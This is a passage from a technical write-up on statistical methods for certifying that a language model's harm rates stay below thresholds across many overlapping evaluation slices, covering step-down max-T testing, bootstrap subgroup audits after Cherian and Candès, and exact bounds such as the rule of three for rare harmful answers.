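The critical value is 6.2, the 80th percentile of the bottom row, which is the fourth smallest of its five numbers. Slice B passes because its statistic, 6.3, is higher. Slice A fails because its statistic only equals the critical value. The single-step version stops here, with one slice certified. The step-down version removes slice B and recomputes the maxima, which are now 6.2, 6.0, 4.4, 5.7 and 4.4. The critical value falls to 6.0, so slice A passes. Slice C is then tested alone and fails, because its statistic of 3.5 is below the new critical value of 4.4. The step-down version therefore certifies two slices.

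The second round doesn't raise the error rate. If testers computed a critical value from the unsafe slices alone, there would be about a 95% chance that no unsafe slice exceeded it. When none does, no unsafe slice passes the first round. That round includes all the unsafe slices and possibly some safe ones, so in every resample its maximum is at least as large as the maximum over the unsafe slices, and its critical value is at least as high. All the unsafe slices are therefore still present in the second round, where the same reasoning applies.

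Step-down testing is a shortcut for closed testing, which certifies a slice only if a joint test rejects the null hypothesis for every group of slices that contains it. With 78 slices, there are about 3 × 10²³ groups. Step-down max-T needs at most 78 rounds, and Hemerik proves that it certifies the same individual slices.

The gain from step-down can be large when most slices are safe. If 60 of 78 independent slices pass in the first round, the critical value for the other 18 falls from about 3.2 to about 2.8. The additional passes belong on a pass list and not in a table of upper bounds, because a slice that passes in a later round can still have a single-step upper bound above τ. Testers must also fix τ in advance for step-down, whereas they can choose it afterwards with single-step bounds.

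Many reports give adjusted p-values instead of a critical value. A slice's adjusted p-value is the smallest familywise error rate at which the procedure would certify it. In the single-step version, this is the share of resamples whose maximum is at least Tₖ, again counting the real data as a resample so that the share is never zero. If 17 of 999 resamples have a maximum of 3.48 or more, the adjusted p-value for Swahili is 18/1,000, or 1.8%. In the step-down version, testers rank the slices from largest Tₖ to smallest and compare each Tₖ with the resampled maximum over that slice and those ranked below it. If a slice then gets a smaller p-value than one ranked above it, they raise the smaller value to match.

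### When some slices are safe and others are not

Westfall and Young originally resampled from a distribution in which every null hypothesis is true. For certification, that would mean simulating a model whose harm rate is exactly τ in every slice. The resulting critical value is correct if all slices are unsafe, so it gives weak control but not necessarily strong control.

Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, give an example with two independent statistics, where the spread of the first becomes very large if the second null hypothesis is false. A critical value calculated with both null hypotheses true has an error rate of exactly 5% when both are true. If the second is false, testers using that same critical value can wrongly reject the first almost half the time.

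Westfall and Young excluded such cases with an assumption called subset pivotality. It requires the joint distribution of the statistics for any set of true null hypotheses to be the same whether the other null hypotheses are true or false. A critical value calculated as if every slice were unsafe then remains correct for the slices that really are unsafe.

The assumption can fail in ordinary problems. Suppose researchers test whether each pair of three variables is correlated, and the first variable is in fact unrelated to the other two. The strength of the dependence between the two sample correlations involving the first variable is then determined by the true correlation between the second and third. The joint distribution of those two statistics therefore depends on whether the null hypothesis for the second and third variables is true. Westfall and Young acknowledged that their methods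 could not handle this problem.

Overlapping slices have the same difficulty. For example, a fraud category might cover five languages, including Swahili, with equal numbers of independent prompts in each. If all five cells have a harm rate of τ, the observed rates in the Swahili cell and the whole category have a correlation of 0.45. If instead the Swahili rate is 5τ and the model never answers harmfully in the other four languages, both slices are still unsafe, because the category's rate is exactly τ. But every harmful answer in the category now comes from the Swahili cell, so the correlation is 1, and a simulation with every cell at τ would understate it.

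Romano and Wolf avoid the assumption by resampling from the observed data without forcing any null hypothesis to be true. Their bootstrap version tests hypotheses of the form θₖ ≤ 0. Setting θₖ = τ − pₖ makes this the hypothesis that slice k is unsafe, and their procedure becomes the one described above. The correlations come from the data, so they reflect the actual mixture of safe and unsafe slices.

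In the limit as the sample grows, the procedure provably keeps the familywise error rate at or below α and certifies every slice whose rate is below τ. The proof mainly requires that the bootstrap correctly reproduce the joint distribution of the estimation errors in large samples. It also uses the fact that removing a slice can never raise the maximum in any resample, so a bootstrap that works for a single joint test also works for the whole step-down procedure.

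Romano and Wolf compared this procedure with Holm's method in simulations of 40 hypotheses with 100 observations each, repeated 10,000 times at a 5% error rate. In one set of simulations, all null hypotheses were true, so every rejection was an error. In another, all were false, as they would be for a model that is safe in every slice.

| Correlation between variables | Any false rejection: Holm | Any false rejection: bootstrap | Correct rejections out of 40: Holm | Correct rejections out of 40: bootstrap |
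|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 4.8% | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 15.6 | 25.1 |

The bootstrap kept its error rate close to 5% throughout. Holm's method became stricter than necessary as the correlation rose, and at 0.9 it found about ten fewer real effects. Without correlation, Holm's error rate was 6.1% because Romano and Wolf used the normal distribution to calculate the individual p-values, which is slightly too lenient with 100 observations. The simulated data were normally distributed, so we can infer little from these error rates about slices with two or three harmful answers.

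### Why shuffling labels cannot test a threshold

Much of the literature on max-T uses permutations instead of the bootstrap, and permutations work better for some safety questions. Suppose testers want to find the slices where a new version of a model differs from the old one. They send a random half of the prompts to each version, then shuffle the version labels many times and record the largest standardised difference across slices in each shuffle. Hemerik proves that the familywise error rate is at most 5% at any sample size if shuffling doesn't change the joint distribution of the statistics for all slices without a real difference.

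Permutation can't test whether a harm rate differs from a fixed threshold. The evaluation has only one set of Swahili verdicts, and shuffling them still leaves 12 harmful answers among 1,200, so every permutation would give the same T of 3.48. Hemerik makes the same point about any test of whether a single average equals a fixed number.

Another exact method randomly flips the sign of each observation's distance from the threshold, but it requires these distances to be symmetric around zero when the rate equals the threshold. With τ at 2%, a harmless answer lies 0.02 below the threshold and a harmful one 0.98 above it, so the distances are far from symmetric.

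One of the two remaining options is for testers to specify a model of the null hypothesis, for instance that each answer is harmful independently with probability τ. For one slice, this gives the exact binomial test, but for 78 overlapping slices testers would also have to specify the harm rate in every cell. The correlations depend on the rates they choose, as the fraud example shows.

The other option is the bootstrap. Testers could shift all observations so that their average equals τ and then resample, or resample the original data and measure each result relative to the observed rate. Hemerik shows that the two procedures are equivalent, and the formula for T*ₖ uses the second. Bioconductor's multtest software likewise shifts and scales the test statistics for general null hypotheses. Because the bootstrap is approximate, a developer can have an exact permutation test for "the new version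 differs from the old one in Swahili" but only an approximate max-T certificate for "the harm rate in Swahili is below 2%".

### Where the gain over Bonferroni comes from

The Bonferroni correction adds up each bound's probability of failing. If two bounds tend to fail in the same evaluations, the sum counts those evaluations twice. Max-T counts each resample once, however many slices exceed the critical value in it. Its gain over Bonferroni comes from removing this double counting, so the gain is small when failures rarely coincide.

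The gain over Bonferroni depends on how much Westfall–Young lowers the critical value. For 100 slices with samples large enough for the normal approximation, Bonferroni's one-sided critical value is 3.29, however correlated the slices are. The margin above the observed rate is proportional to the critical value and inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the number of prompts needed for a given margin is proportional to the square of the critical value.

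| 100 slices made up of | Critical value for max-T | Prompts saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent slices | 3.28 | 0.4% |
| Ten copies each of ten independent slices | 2.57 | 39% |
| 100 copies of one slice | 1.64 | 75% |

In the middle row, the testers are in effect examining ten distinct slices, and max-T accounts for this using the data, so nobody has to identify the copies. The reduction in sample size is smaller if the testers also want a good chance of certifying a safe slice, because part of the sample then guards against bad luck, and no correction affects that part. For an 80% chance, the middle row's reduction falls to about 32%. Timans and colleagues describe the same pattern for their own method, which is related to max-T. It gains nothing over Bonferroni when the tests are independent and gains the most when they are perfectly correlated.

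Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic Optimality of the Westfall-Young Permutation Procedure for Multiple Testing Under Dependence*, show that in some settings no other single cut-off can do noticeably better than the Westfall–Young cut-off. They compare it with an ideal cut-off, the highest one that keeps the familywise error rate within α when every hypothesis with a p-value below it is rejected. Finding the ideal cut-off would require knowing which null hypotheses are true and exactly how their p-values depend on each other. As the number of hypotheses grows, the Westfall–Young cut-off at level α becomes almost certain to be at least as high as the ideal cut-off at any level slightly below α.

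The theorem assumes that the p-values of the true null hypotheses fall into independent blocks, and that the largest block is small compared with the square root of the number of blocks. Permuting the data must leave the joint distribution of these p-values unchanged, and each individual test must be accurate. The number of false null hypotheses must also be small compared with the number of blocks.

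The last condition suits genetics, where researchers may test thousands of genes and expect a handful to matter. In certification, a false null hypothesis is a safe slice, so most null hypotheses are usually false. The condition would hold only for a model that is unsafe almost everywhere. The proof also relies on permutations, which can't test whether a harm rate is below a threshold. It therefore doesn't show that bootstrap max-T is optimal for certifying harm rates, although bootstrap max-T removes the same double counting.

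Meinshausen and colleagues also simulated between 100 and 10,000 hypotheses, of which ten were false. When correlations were strong, the Westfall–Young method found between 20% and 250% more of the real effects than Holm's method. The step-down version did barely better than the single-step one because it could correctly remove at most ten hypotheses. It has many more to remove in an evaluation where most slices are safe.

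The 78 slices of the 12-by-5 evaluation are closer to independence than their overlap suggests. If the testers draw the prompts for each cell separately, the 60 cells are independent and require a critical value of 3.14. Adding the 18 larger slices can raise this to at most 3.21, the value for 78 independent slices. Bonferroni's value is 3.22, so single-step max-T needs at most about 5% fewer prompts than Bonferroni. The saving is even smaller for an evaluation that reports only separate harm categories, each with its own prompts.

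Max-T benefits only from correlated sampling errors, not from correlated true harm rates. A model with weak safeguards against fraud may also have weak safeguards against cybercrime, but a lucky draw of fraud prompts doesn't affect the observed rate on a separate set of cybercrime prompts.

Translating the same prompts into every language can lower the critical value considerably. Suppose the testers write 100 prompts per category and translate each into all five languages, and the model's five answers always receive the same verdict. The 60 cells then contain only 12 distinct results, and each language slice has the same observed rate as the whole evaluation. The critical value falls to about 2.65, so the testers need roughly a third fewer prompts than with Bonferroni. Verdicts on real translations don't always agree, so the reduction would be smaller. To get any reduction, the testers must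 draw all five versions of a prompt together in each resample. Drawing them separately would put the critical value back near 3.2 and understate the sampling error of the category totals.

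## How do subgroup audits bound every slice at once?

The max-T correction divides each slice's error by the slice's own standard error, which is unreliable when a slice has few or no harmful answers. Cherian and Candès designed a related bootstrap for fairness audits that scales the errors differently and can handle infinitely many slices. They applied it to prediction errors, not to harmful answers from language models, so this section adapts their method for the harm-rate formulas and the figures for the 12-by-5 evaluation.

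### From disparities to harm rates

The audit needs a fixed model and a set of records that its developers did not use in training. Each record has an input and a true outcome, and Cherian and Candès assume that all n records are independent draws from one distribution. The auditor chooses a loss L, which scores the model's output on each record, and a target θ. The disparity of a group G is its average loss minus the target:

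ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ.

For harm rates, L is 1 if the judge marks the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, the target is zero, and G is a slice. The disparity is then the slice's harm rate p.

The auditor can measure other quantities by changing the loss or the target. If the target is the English harm rate, the disparity of the Korean slice is the gap between the Korean and English harm rates. The auditor has to estimate that target from the same records and recompute it in every resample. Testers who also want to bound how often the model refuses benign prompts could run two audits, each with half the error probability. Cherian and Candès recommend this split for auditing two kinds of error together, and it is only slightly conservative here because the two audits use separate records.

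The method requires a verdict on every answer. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes later work by Gao and Gronsbell that relaxes this requirement for fixed classifiers by combining labelled and unlabelled audit data.

### Why one margin for all slices fails

The simplest simultaneous bound adds the same margin to every observed rate, namely the 95th percentile of the largest error across all slices. Cherian and Candès reject it because errors in tiny slices do not shrink as the evaluation grows. A slice with one prompt has an observed rate of 0% or 100%, however many prompts the other slices have. When such slices are included, the bootstrap can't estimate the largest error reliably. Even if it could, errors in the smallest slices would determine the margin even for the largest ones.

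Their Algorithm 1 multiplies each error by the slice's share of the data. Let q be that share and p̂ the observed harm rate. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Draw n answers with replacement from all n answers together.
2. For each slice, recompute its share q* and its harm rate p̂* in the resample.
3. Record the largest value of q × q* × (p̂* − p̂) across all slices.
4. Repeat many times, and let t* be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

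The upper bound for each slice is p̂ + t*/q².

The multiplication removes the division by slice size. If h is the share of all answers that are both in the slice and harmful, the expression in step 3 equals q × h* − q* × h. A slice with 3 of 6,000 prompts is absent from about 5% of resamples. In those resamples its rate is undefined, but the expression is zero.

The drawback is the q² in the bound, which gives a slice with 10% of the data a margin 25 times that of a slice with 50%. The table gives the margins for the 12-by-5 evaluation in percentage points, assuming a 1% harm rate in every cell and normally distributed errors.

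| Slice | Share of prompts | One margin for all | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 3.1 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| One language | 1/5 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 0.92 |
| One category | 1/12 | 3.1 | 30 | 1.4 |
| One cell | 1/60 | 3.1 | 760 | 3.2 |

Algorithm 1 gives the tightest bound for the whole evaluation, but its bound for a single cell is 100% or more, which is meaningless because no harm rate can exceed 100%. In Cherian and Candès's own example, Algorithm 1 also produced useful bounds only for the largest groups.

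### The rescaled bound

Algorithm 2 repeats the procedure but divides each recorded value by a scaling factor ŝ before taking the maximum. The bound becomes p̂ + t* × ŝ/q², where t* now comes from the rescaled values. The factor combines the slice's share raised to the power 3/2 with a standard deviation. A setting w₀ controls whether the standard deviation comes mainly from the slice itself or from all the data pooled. Cherian and Candès recommend making w₀ infinite, which uses only the pooled value σ̂, because estimating each slice's variance can make the bounds less reliable in small samples.

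With that setting, ŝ = q^(3/2) × σ̂, and the bound reduces to

U = p̂ + t* × σ̂/√q.

A slice with 10% of the data now gets a margin only √5 (about 2.24) times that of a slice with 50%. The quantity t* × √n plays the same role as the max-T critical value c, so the margin can also be written as c × σ̂/√(n × q). This is the max-T bound with one pooled standard deviation for all slices. A slice with no harmful answers still gets a margin if there are harmful answers elsewhere in the data.

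The formula applies only to slices above a size cutoff, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% of the data in their experiments. Below the cutoff, the cutoff replaces q in ŝ, and the margin grows faster as the slice shrinks. Each cell of the 12-by-5 evaluation holds 1.7% of the data, which is just large enough. If testers split each cell equally among five prompt styles, each part would hold a third of 1% of the data, and its margin would be 5.2 times what the simple formula gives.

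Other studies also treat very small groups as a separate problem. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which builds on Cherian and Candès, warns about statistical uncertainty in tiny subgroups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes tests that adapt to group size and derives its large-sample results only for subgroups that are large enough.

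Because the standard deviation is pooled, one very unsafe slice can widen the margin for all the others. Suppose 59 cells have a harm rate of 1% and one has a rate of 30%. Errors in the unsafe cell are almost four times as large as the pooled value implies, so that cell produces nearly all the maxima. The critical value rises from about 3.2 to 6.2, and the margin for a safe cell rises from 3.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Step-down testing doesn't help, because the unsafe cell never passes and is never removed. Using each slice's own standard deviation would avoid this problem but bring back the difficulty with rare harms.

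Cherian and Candès present their algorithms for lower bounds. To get an upper bound, they keep the same t* and add the margin instead of subtracting it. Here t* measures how far resampled rates rise above the observed rate, but an upper bound fails when the observed rate is too low. Reusing t* is still justified in large samples, where errors in the two directions have the same distribution.

For rare harms, upward resampling errors give a more cautious bound than downward ones. If a slice has 3 harmful answers among 500, its observed rate is 0.6%. A resample can't fall more than 0.6 points below that rate, but about one resample in a thousand rises at least 1.4 points above it. At the 0.1% error level, the bound is therefore 2.0% with upward errors and at most 1.2% with downward errors. Both are too low, since the exact binomial bound is 2.6%.

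Upward errors in small cells also raise the upper bounds for larger slices. If every cell had exactly one harmful answer among its 100 prompts, the critical value would be about 4.1 instead of the 3.2 used in the table. The upper bound for Swahili, with 12 harmful answers among 1,200, would rise from 1.9% to 2.2%, so Swahili would no longer meet a 2% threshold.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 states that, as the sample grows, the probability that all the bounds hold together converges to exactly 1 − α. It requires the following:

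- The records are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The loss is bounded, which a harm label always is.
- The loss varies within at least one slice, so at least one slice has both harmful and harmless answers.
- The collection of slices has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.
- If the auditor estimates the target, the estimate behaves like an average in large samples. A target of zero needs no estimate.

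The VC dimension measures how flexibly a collection of slices can pick out subsets of the data. It is the largest number of points for which every possible subset has a slice that picks out exactly that subset. Suppose each slice consists of all prompts between two chosen lengths. With two prompts of different lengths, a range can include both, either one alone, or neither. With three prompts, no range includes the shortest and longest but excludes the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2, even though there are infinitely many ranges.

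Any finite collection of slices satisfies the condition. A collection needs 2⁷ = 128 different slices to match every subset of seven points, so 78 slices have a VC dimension of at most 6. The condition excludes collections such as "every possible set of prompts", which would include a slice containing only the prompts that happened to get harmless answers. That slice's observed harm rate would be zero, whatever its true rate.

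The proof rewrites each scaled error as an average over records, plus a remainder that vanishes as the sample grows. With a finite VC dimension, these averages approach a joint normal distribution across all slices, and the bootstrap approaches the same distribution. The largest error in the resamples therefore has the same limiting distribution as the largest real error. The proof also requires the scaling factor to stay away from zero, which the size cutoff guarantees. The journal version by Cherian and Candès adds that other scaling factors would work if they can be estimated consistently across all slices and stay away from zero.

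The theorem gives no minimum sample size. Cherian and Candès accept this because a method valid at every sample size can only guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α, which usually means wider bounds. Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) give an example of these wider bounds in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*. Their method bounds a whole curve of error rates at once, so that users can choose a classifier's cutoff after seeing the data. In safety evaluation, the curve could show how often a harmful answer gets past a content filter at each setting.

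Nguyen and colleagues' finite-sample bound adds √((1 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) to every point on the curve, where δ is the error probability. With 6,000 prompts and δ = 5%, this margin is 1.8 percentage points, so no filter setting could meet a 1% threshold. Reducing the margin to half a percentage point would take about 80,000 prompts. The bound is this wide because it doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. They also offer a bootstrap version, which adapts to the variance but is valid only in large samples.

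They recommend using enough resamples to estimate the critical value to within 1%. Cherian and Candès used 500 in their simulations. For 78 independent slices at a 5% error rate, 500 resamples would give the critical value a standard error of nearly 2%, so testers would need several thousand.

### Upper bounds or yes/no certificates

Cherian and Candès also offer a method that gives only a yes or no for each slice. For harm rates, their Algorithm 3 compares the number of harmful answers in a slice with the number expected at the threshold τ. It certifies the slice if the observed number is lower by at least a margin k. The bootstrap sets a single k for all slices.

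Using the same margin in counts for every slice makes it hard for small slices to pass. Suppose τ is 2% and the observed harm rate across all 6,000 prompts is 1%. Under the normal approximation, the margin k is about 13. The whole evaluation passes easily, with 60 harmful answers compared with the 120 expected at a rate of τ. A language slice has an expected count of 24, so it needs 11 or fewer harmful answers to pass, and Swahili fails with 12. The expected count is 10 for a category and 2 for a cell, so neither could pass even with no harmful answers.

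Under the same assumptions as Theorem 3.1, the probability of issuing any false certificate is at most α in the limit (Theorem 3.2). The error rate equals α only if every slice has a harm rate equal to the threshold τ, and otherwise the method is usually stricter than necessary. Upper bounds have an error rate of exactly α in the limit for any mixture of harm rates, and let testers choose τ afterwards.

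Algorithm 3's one advantage is speed on certain infinite collections of slices. Its test statistic is a sum over records, so a computer can search all possible intervals efficiently without listing them. Cherian and Candès describe a rescaled version that treats small slices better but loses this speed. An evaluation with 78 listed slices gains nothing from the faster search, so upper bounds are the better choice.

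Later work sometimes uses "certification" for the opposite claim. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, certify violations. Their null hypothesis is that a disparity is within tolerance, and they limit false declarations that it exceeds tolerance. For several groups at once, they control the false discovery rate, but they prove this only for groups that don't overlap. Certifying violations suits a regulator who has to justify an accusation, but not a developer who has to show that a slice is safe.

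### How well the bounds held in experiments

Cherian and Candès tested both methods on simulated data, where they knew the true losses. They set the error rate at 10% and repeated each setting 200 times. In two of the simulations, a fitted line predicted an outcome, the loss was the squared prediction error, and the slices were intervals of the input. One had equal noise everywhere and a true loss of about 1 in every interval. The threshold was also 1, so every certificate was false. In the other, the noise grew along the input range, and the collection contained 55 intervals.

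The third simulation audited prediction ranges designed to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The loss was a yes/no label, as in a harm evaluation. The collection had 1,275 intervals, and an audit of that size with 1,600 records took less than seven seconds on a 2020 laptop.

| Records | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any false certificate, equal noise (target: at most 10%) | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
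| Any false certificate, growing noise, threshold 0.5 (target: at most 10%) | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| All rescaled bounds hold, growing noise (target: 90%) | 84.0% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| All rescaled bounds hold, prediction ranges (target: 90%) | 81.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 91.0% |

With 200 repetitions, a true error rate of 10% would usually produce a figure between 6% and 14%. The 17% for equal noise and the 19% failure rate of the rescaled bounds at 200 records are therefore too high to be due to chance. A failure rate of almost twice the target is a serious gap for a safety certificate, although Cherian and Candès call the gap between nominal and actual coverage minimal even in small samples. By 1,600 records, all the figures are consistent with the guarantee.

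In the growing-noise simulation, the bounds were slightly more powerful than the yes/no certificates, although the journal version describes them as slightly less powerful. With 1,600 records and a threshold of 0.5, the rescaled bounds certified 74% of the intervals that should have been certified, compared with 71% for Algorithm 3. At smaller sample sizes, some of this advantage may come from bounds that were too narrow.

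None of these simulations involved rare events. The prediction ranges missed about 10% of outcomes, so 1,600 records contained about 160 misses. At a harm rate of 1%, testers would need about 16,000 prompts to see 160 harmful answers. The convergence in the table therefore doesn't show that 1,600 prompts are enough for a safety evaluation.

The method also produced useful bounds on real data. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, had defended its software by citing the positive predictive value, the share of defendants rated high-risk who reoffended. Cherian and Candès used 2,525 high-risk ratings to compare this share for African-American and Caucasian defendants. With 90% confidence, it was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American defendants.

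That comparison involved only one group, so it didn't need a simultaneous method. They then computed 90% intervals that hold simultaneously for 58 groups formed from race, sex and age, each compared with all Caucasian defendants. They concluded that the results supported Northpointe's claim of parity for several African-American subgroups but not all. The predictive value appeared higher for younger men.

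Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, ran Algorithm 1 on similar simulated data and got worse results. In 2,000 repetitions with two, five or ten separate groups, the bootstrap's coverage was 89% to 93% with 2,000 to 8,000 records, below the nominal 95%, and larger samples brought no clear improvement. If these figures apply to the bounds as Cherian and Candès define them, they are hard to reconcile with Theorem 3.1.

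A mismatch in the comparison could explain the coverage figures. Algorithm 1 produces one-sided bounds, whereas Tang and colleagues' method produces two-sided regions. If the comparison applied the one-sided critical value in both directions, each side would fail about 5% of the time, and coverage would approach 90%. Coverage for two groups is close to 90% at every sample size, and coverage for ten groups moves slightly towards 90% as the sample grows. This is only a conjecture, but testing the one-sided bounds alone would settle it.

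Tang and colleagues also object that the bootstrap is slow. Their slowest setting took 50 minutes, but if that covers all 2,000 repetitions, one audit takes about 1.5 seconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to collect and judge 6,000 answers.

Their alternative, empirical likelihood, builds a confidence region by reweighting the observed records. In the same simulations, its coverage was closer to 95%, ranging from 94% to 95%. The joint test assumes that no group's result is determined by the others. This assumption fails if the collection includes both the cells and their total, and all the cells have the same harm rate.

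The bigger problem for safety is that these audits certify a model as fair when a test fails to find a disparity. The FDA did not accept this kind of evidence for new diabetes drugs. If testers applied the same rule to harm rates, with τ at 1% and 20 prompts, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the model is safe only if there were at least two harmful answers. A model with a true harm rate of 5% would get its certificate 74% of the time.

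### When the evaluation fixes the number of prompts per cell

Cherian and Candès draw their resamples from all records together, so the size of each slice varies between resamples. A cell with 100 of the 6,000 prompts would typically have between 80 and 120 in a resample. This variation is appropriate if the testers sampled prompts at random from user traffic and sorted them into categories afterwards. In the 12-by-5 evaluation, the testers wrote exactly 100 prompts for each cell, so a repeat would also have 100 per cell.

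As in the max-T procedure, the resampling should follow the same design, with n_c draws from each cell of n_c prompts. The records no longer come from a single distribution, so Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply as stated. A simpler argument gives the same result for a fixed, finite set of cells. As every cell grows, the central limit theorem applies to each one separately, and resampling within cells reproduces their joint distribution. The resampled largest error across the slices then has the right distribution in the limit, provided at least one slice has both harmful and harmless answers.

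Pooled resampling usually makes little difference when all harm rates are low. When harm rates differ greatly between cells, it overstates the totals' uncertainty because it treats the mix of cells as random. Suppose a category has 500 prompts, and the model's harm rate is 50% in Swahili and zero in the other four languages. The category's standard error is 1.3 percentage points with pooled resampling but 1.0 with resampling within cells. If the Swahili rate is 10%, the standard errors are 0.63 and 0.60 points.

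Resampling within cells has its own bias, which matters when cells are very small. On average, it estimates the variance of a cell's rate as (n_c − 1)/n_c times the true value, where n_c is the number of prompts in the cell. The estimate is 1% too low with 100 prompts and 20% too low with five, and a cell with one prompt appears to have no sampling error. Testers who divide their prompts among hundreds of tiny cells can't rely on this method.

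Fixed cells also change the meaning of the totals. In a random sample of traffic, each slice's share estimates how often users send such prompts. With 100 prompts per cell, the shares reflect only the testers' design, so the testers have to choose a weight w_c for each cell. The harm rate of a larger slice is then

p = Σ w_c × p_c,

where the weights within each slice add up to 1.

The choice of weights can decide whether a category counts as safe. Suppose the true harm rate for fraud prompts is 0.5% in English, 4% in Swahili and 1% in each of the other three languages. With equal weights, the category's rate is 1.5%. If English makes up 80% of traffic and each of the other languages 5%, weighting by traffic gives 0.75%. A certificate that the rate is below 1% would be false with equal weights but true with traffic weights, so testers need to state which weights they used.

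Unequal weights also reduce precision. The bound for a larger slice becomes

U = p̂ + c × σ̂ × √(Σ w_c²/n_c),

where testers get c by dividing each slice's resampled error by σ̂ × √(Σ w_c²/n_c) before taking the maximum. With equal weights and equal cells, this is the same margin as before. With 80% of the weight on English, the 500 fraud prompts give only as much precision as about 154 equally weighted ones, because the result depends mostly on the 100 English prompts. Testers who know in advance that they will use traffic weights can write more prompts for the English cell, but they should fix the weights before seeing any results. Otherwise they could choose the weighting that brings a failed category below the threshold.

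## How many prompts does a slice need when harms are rare?

Cherian and Candès proved their guarantee for large samples, and their simulations contained many errors. A safety evaluation often finds very few harmful answers. If a slice has a true harm rate of 1%, 100 prompts will produce no harmful answers 37% of the time. If every cell of the 12-by-5 evaluation had that rate, about 22 of the 60 cells would show no harmful answers. The testers would need to know how high the harm rate in those cells could be.

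### Resampling zeros

When a sample has no harmful answers, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. If all 6,000 answers are harmless, Algorithm 1 therefore gives every slice an upper bound of 0%. Algorithm 2 gives no bound, because it divides by the pooled standard deviation, which is zero.

Suppose a model never answers harmfully except in one cell, where its harm rate is 1%. In 37% of evaluations, no harmful answers appear in that cell or anywhere else. With τ at 1%, Algorithm 1 then certifies all 78 slices, including the unsafe one, so the familywise error rate is at least 37% instead of 5%. Theorem 3.1 covers this model, because harmful answers are possible in the cell even when the sample has none, but it only implies that the problem diminishes as the sample grows. With 1,000 prompts in the cell, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be 0.004%.

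The same defect can make a small improvement look certain. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, gave two models 72 programming tasks and let them try again when an automatic check rejected the first answer. For one model, the second try turned five failures into successes and no successes into failures. The bootstrap interval for the improvement ran from 1.4 to 13.9 percentage points, which excludes zero, yet the exact test gave a p-value of 6.25%. A resample shows no improvement only if it misses all five tasks, which happens about 0.6% of the time. No resample can show the second try making results worse, because it never turned a success into a failure in the data. Rykhtik later added exact binomial bounds with a Bonferroni correction, and these included zero for all four of the study's comparisons.

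In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo measured how often 95% intervals for a single rate contain the true value. The simulations used 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions per setting. The ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. In the worst setting, the figure was 17%. A sample of ten items at a true rate of 2% could explain this, since 82% of such samples contain no failures and therefore give an interval containing only 0%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true rate at least 95% of the time in every setting.

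### Borrowing the variance from other slices

Algorithm 2 gives a cell with no harmful answers a margin if there are harmful answers in other cells. When 1% of all 6,000 answers are harmful, that margin, and therefore the clean cell's upper bound, is 3.2% under the normal approximation. The exact bound with a Bonferroni correction for 78 slices is 7.1%.

The difference matters for a slice whose true harm rate is 4%. It shows no harms in 1.7% of evaluations, and in each of those the pooled bound is below 4%. Bonferroni allows each slice a 0.064% chance of error, so this slice uses 26 times its share. One such slice doesn't push the familywise error rate above 5%, but it uses a third of that allowance.

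Real counts would give a higher critical value than the normal approximation, because Cherian and Candès use upward resampling errors. If 60 harmful answers fall at random on 60 cells, typically 22 cells have none, 22 have one, 11 have two, four have three and one has four. When we resample within these cells, the 95th percentile of the largest error is five extra harmful answers in a cell, and the bound for a cell with no harmful answers becomes 5%.

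That is closer to 7.1%, but the extra margin comes entirely from cells that had harmful answers. If only six answers in the whole evaluation were harmful, each in a different cell, the same calculation would give the clean cell a bound of 3%, even though the evidence about that cell would still be the same 100 harmless answers. Using variance from other cells makes sense if all cells have similar harm rates, but the testers don't know whether they do.

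The normal approximation is also too lenient when harmful answers are few but not zero. With a critical value of 3.2 and τ at 2%, max-T certifies a language slice with up to 12 harmful answers among 1,200. A language whose true rate is exactly 2% has 12 or fewer harmful answers 0.5% of the time, about eight times its Bonferroni share. The exact bound for 12 harmful answers is 2.3%, so an exact test would not certify the slice. Bootstrapping the max-T statistic corrects part of this error. If a resample has 4 harmful answers instead of 12, its standard error is small and its T* is 4.0. Such resamples raise the critical value.

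Testers could instead calculate the standard error at the threshold, as √(τ(1 − τ)/n), which is never zero. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single rate, uses the same idea. For slices with no harmful answers, this test can require too few prompts or too many. At τ = 1% and an error level of 5%, it certifies a slice after 268 harmless answers, although a slice at the threshold produces that result 6.8% of the time. At the Bonferroni level for 78 slices, it requires about 1,030 prompts, although 732 are enough.

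### The rule of three and its extension to many slices

The exact bound avoids these problems because it uses the binomial distribution directly. With no harmful answers it is u = 1 − α^(1/n), which means that −ln(1 − u) = −ln(α)/n. For small u, the left side is almost equal to u. With α at 5%, −ln(α) is 2.996, so

u ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this rule of three known to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it for samples of more than 30 patients and urge surgeons to remember it when a reported complication rate is zero. An operation performed 100 times without complications could still have a complication rate of 3%.

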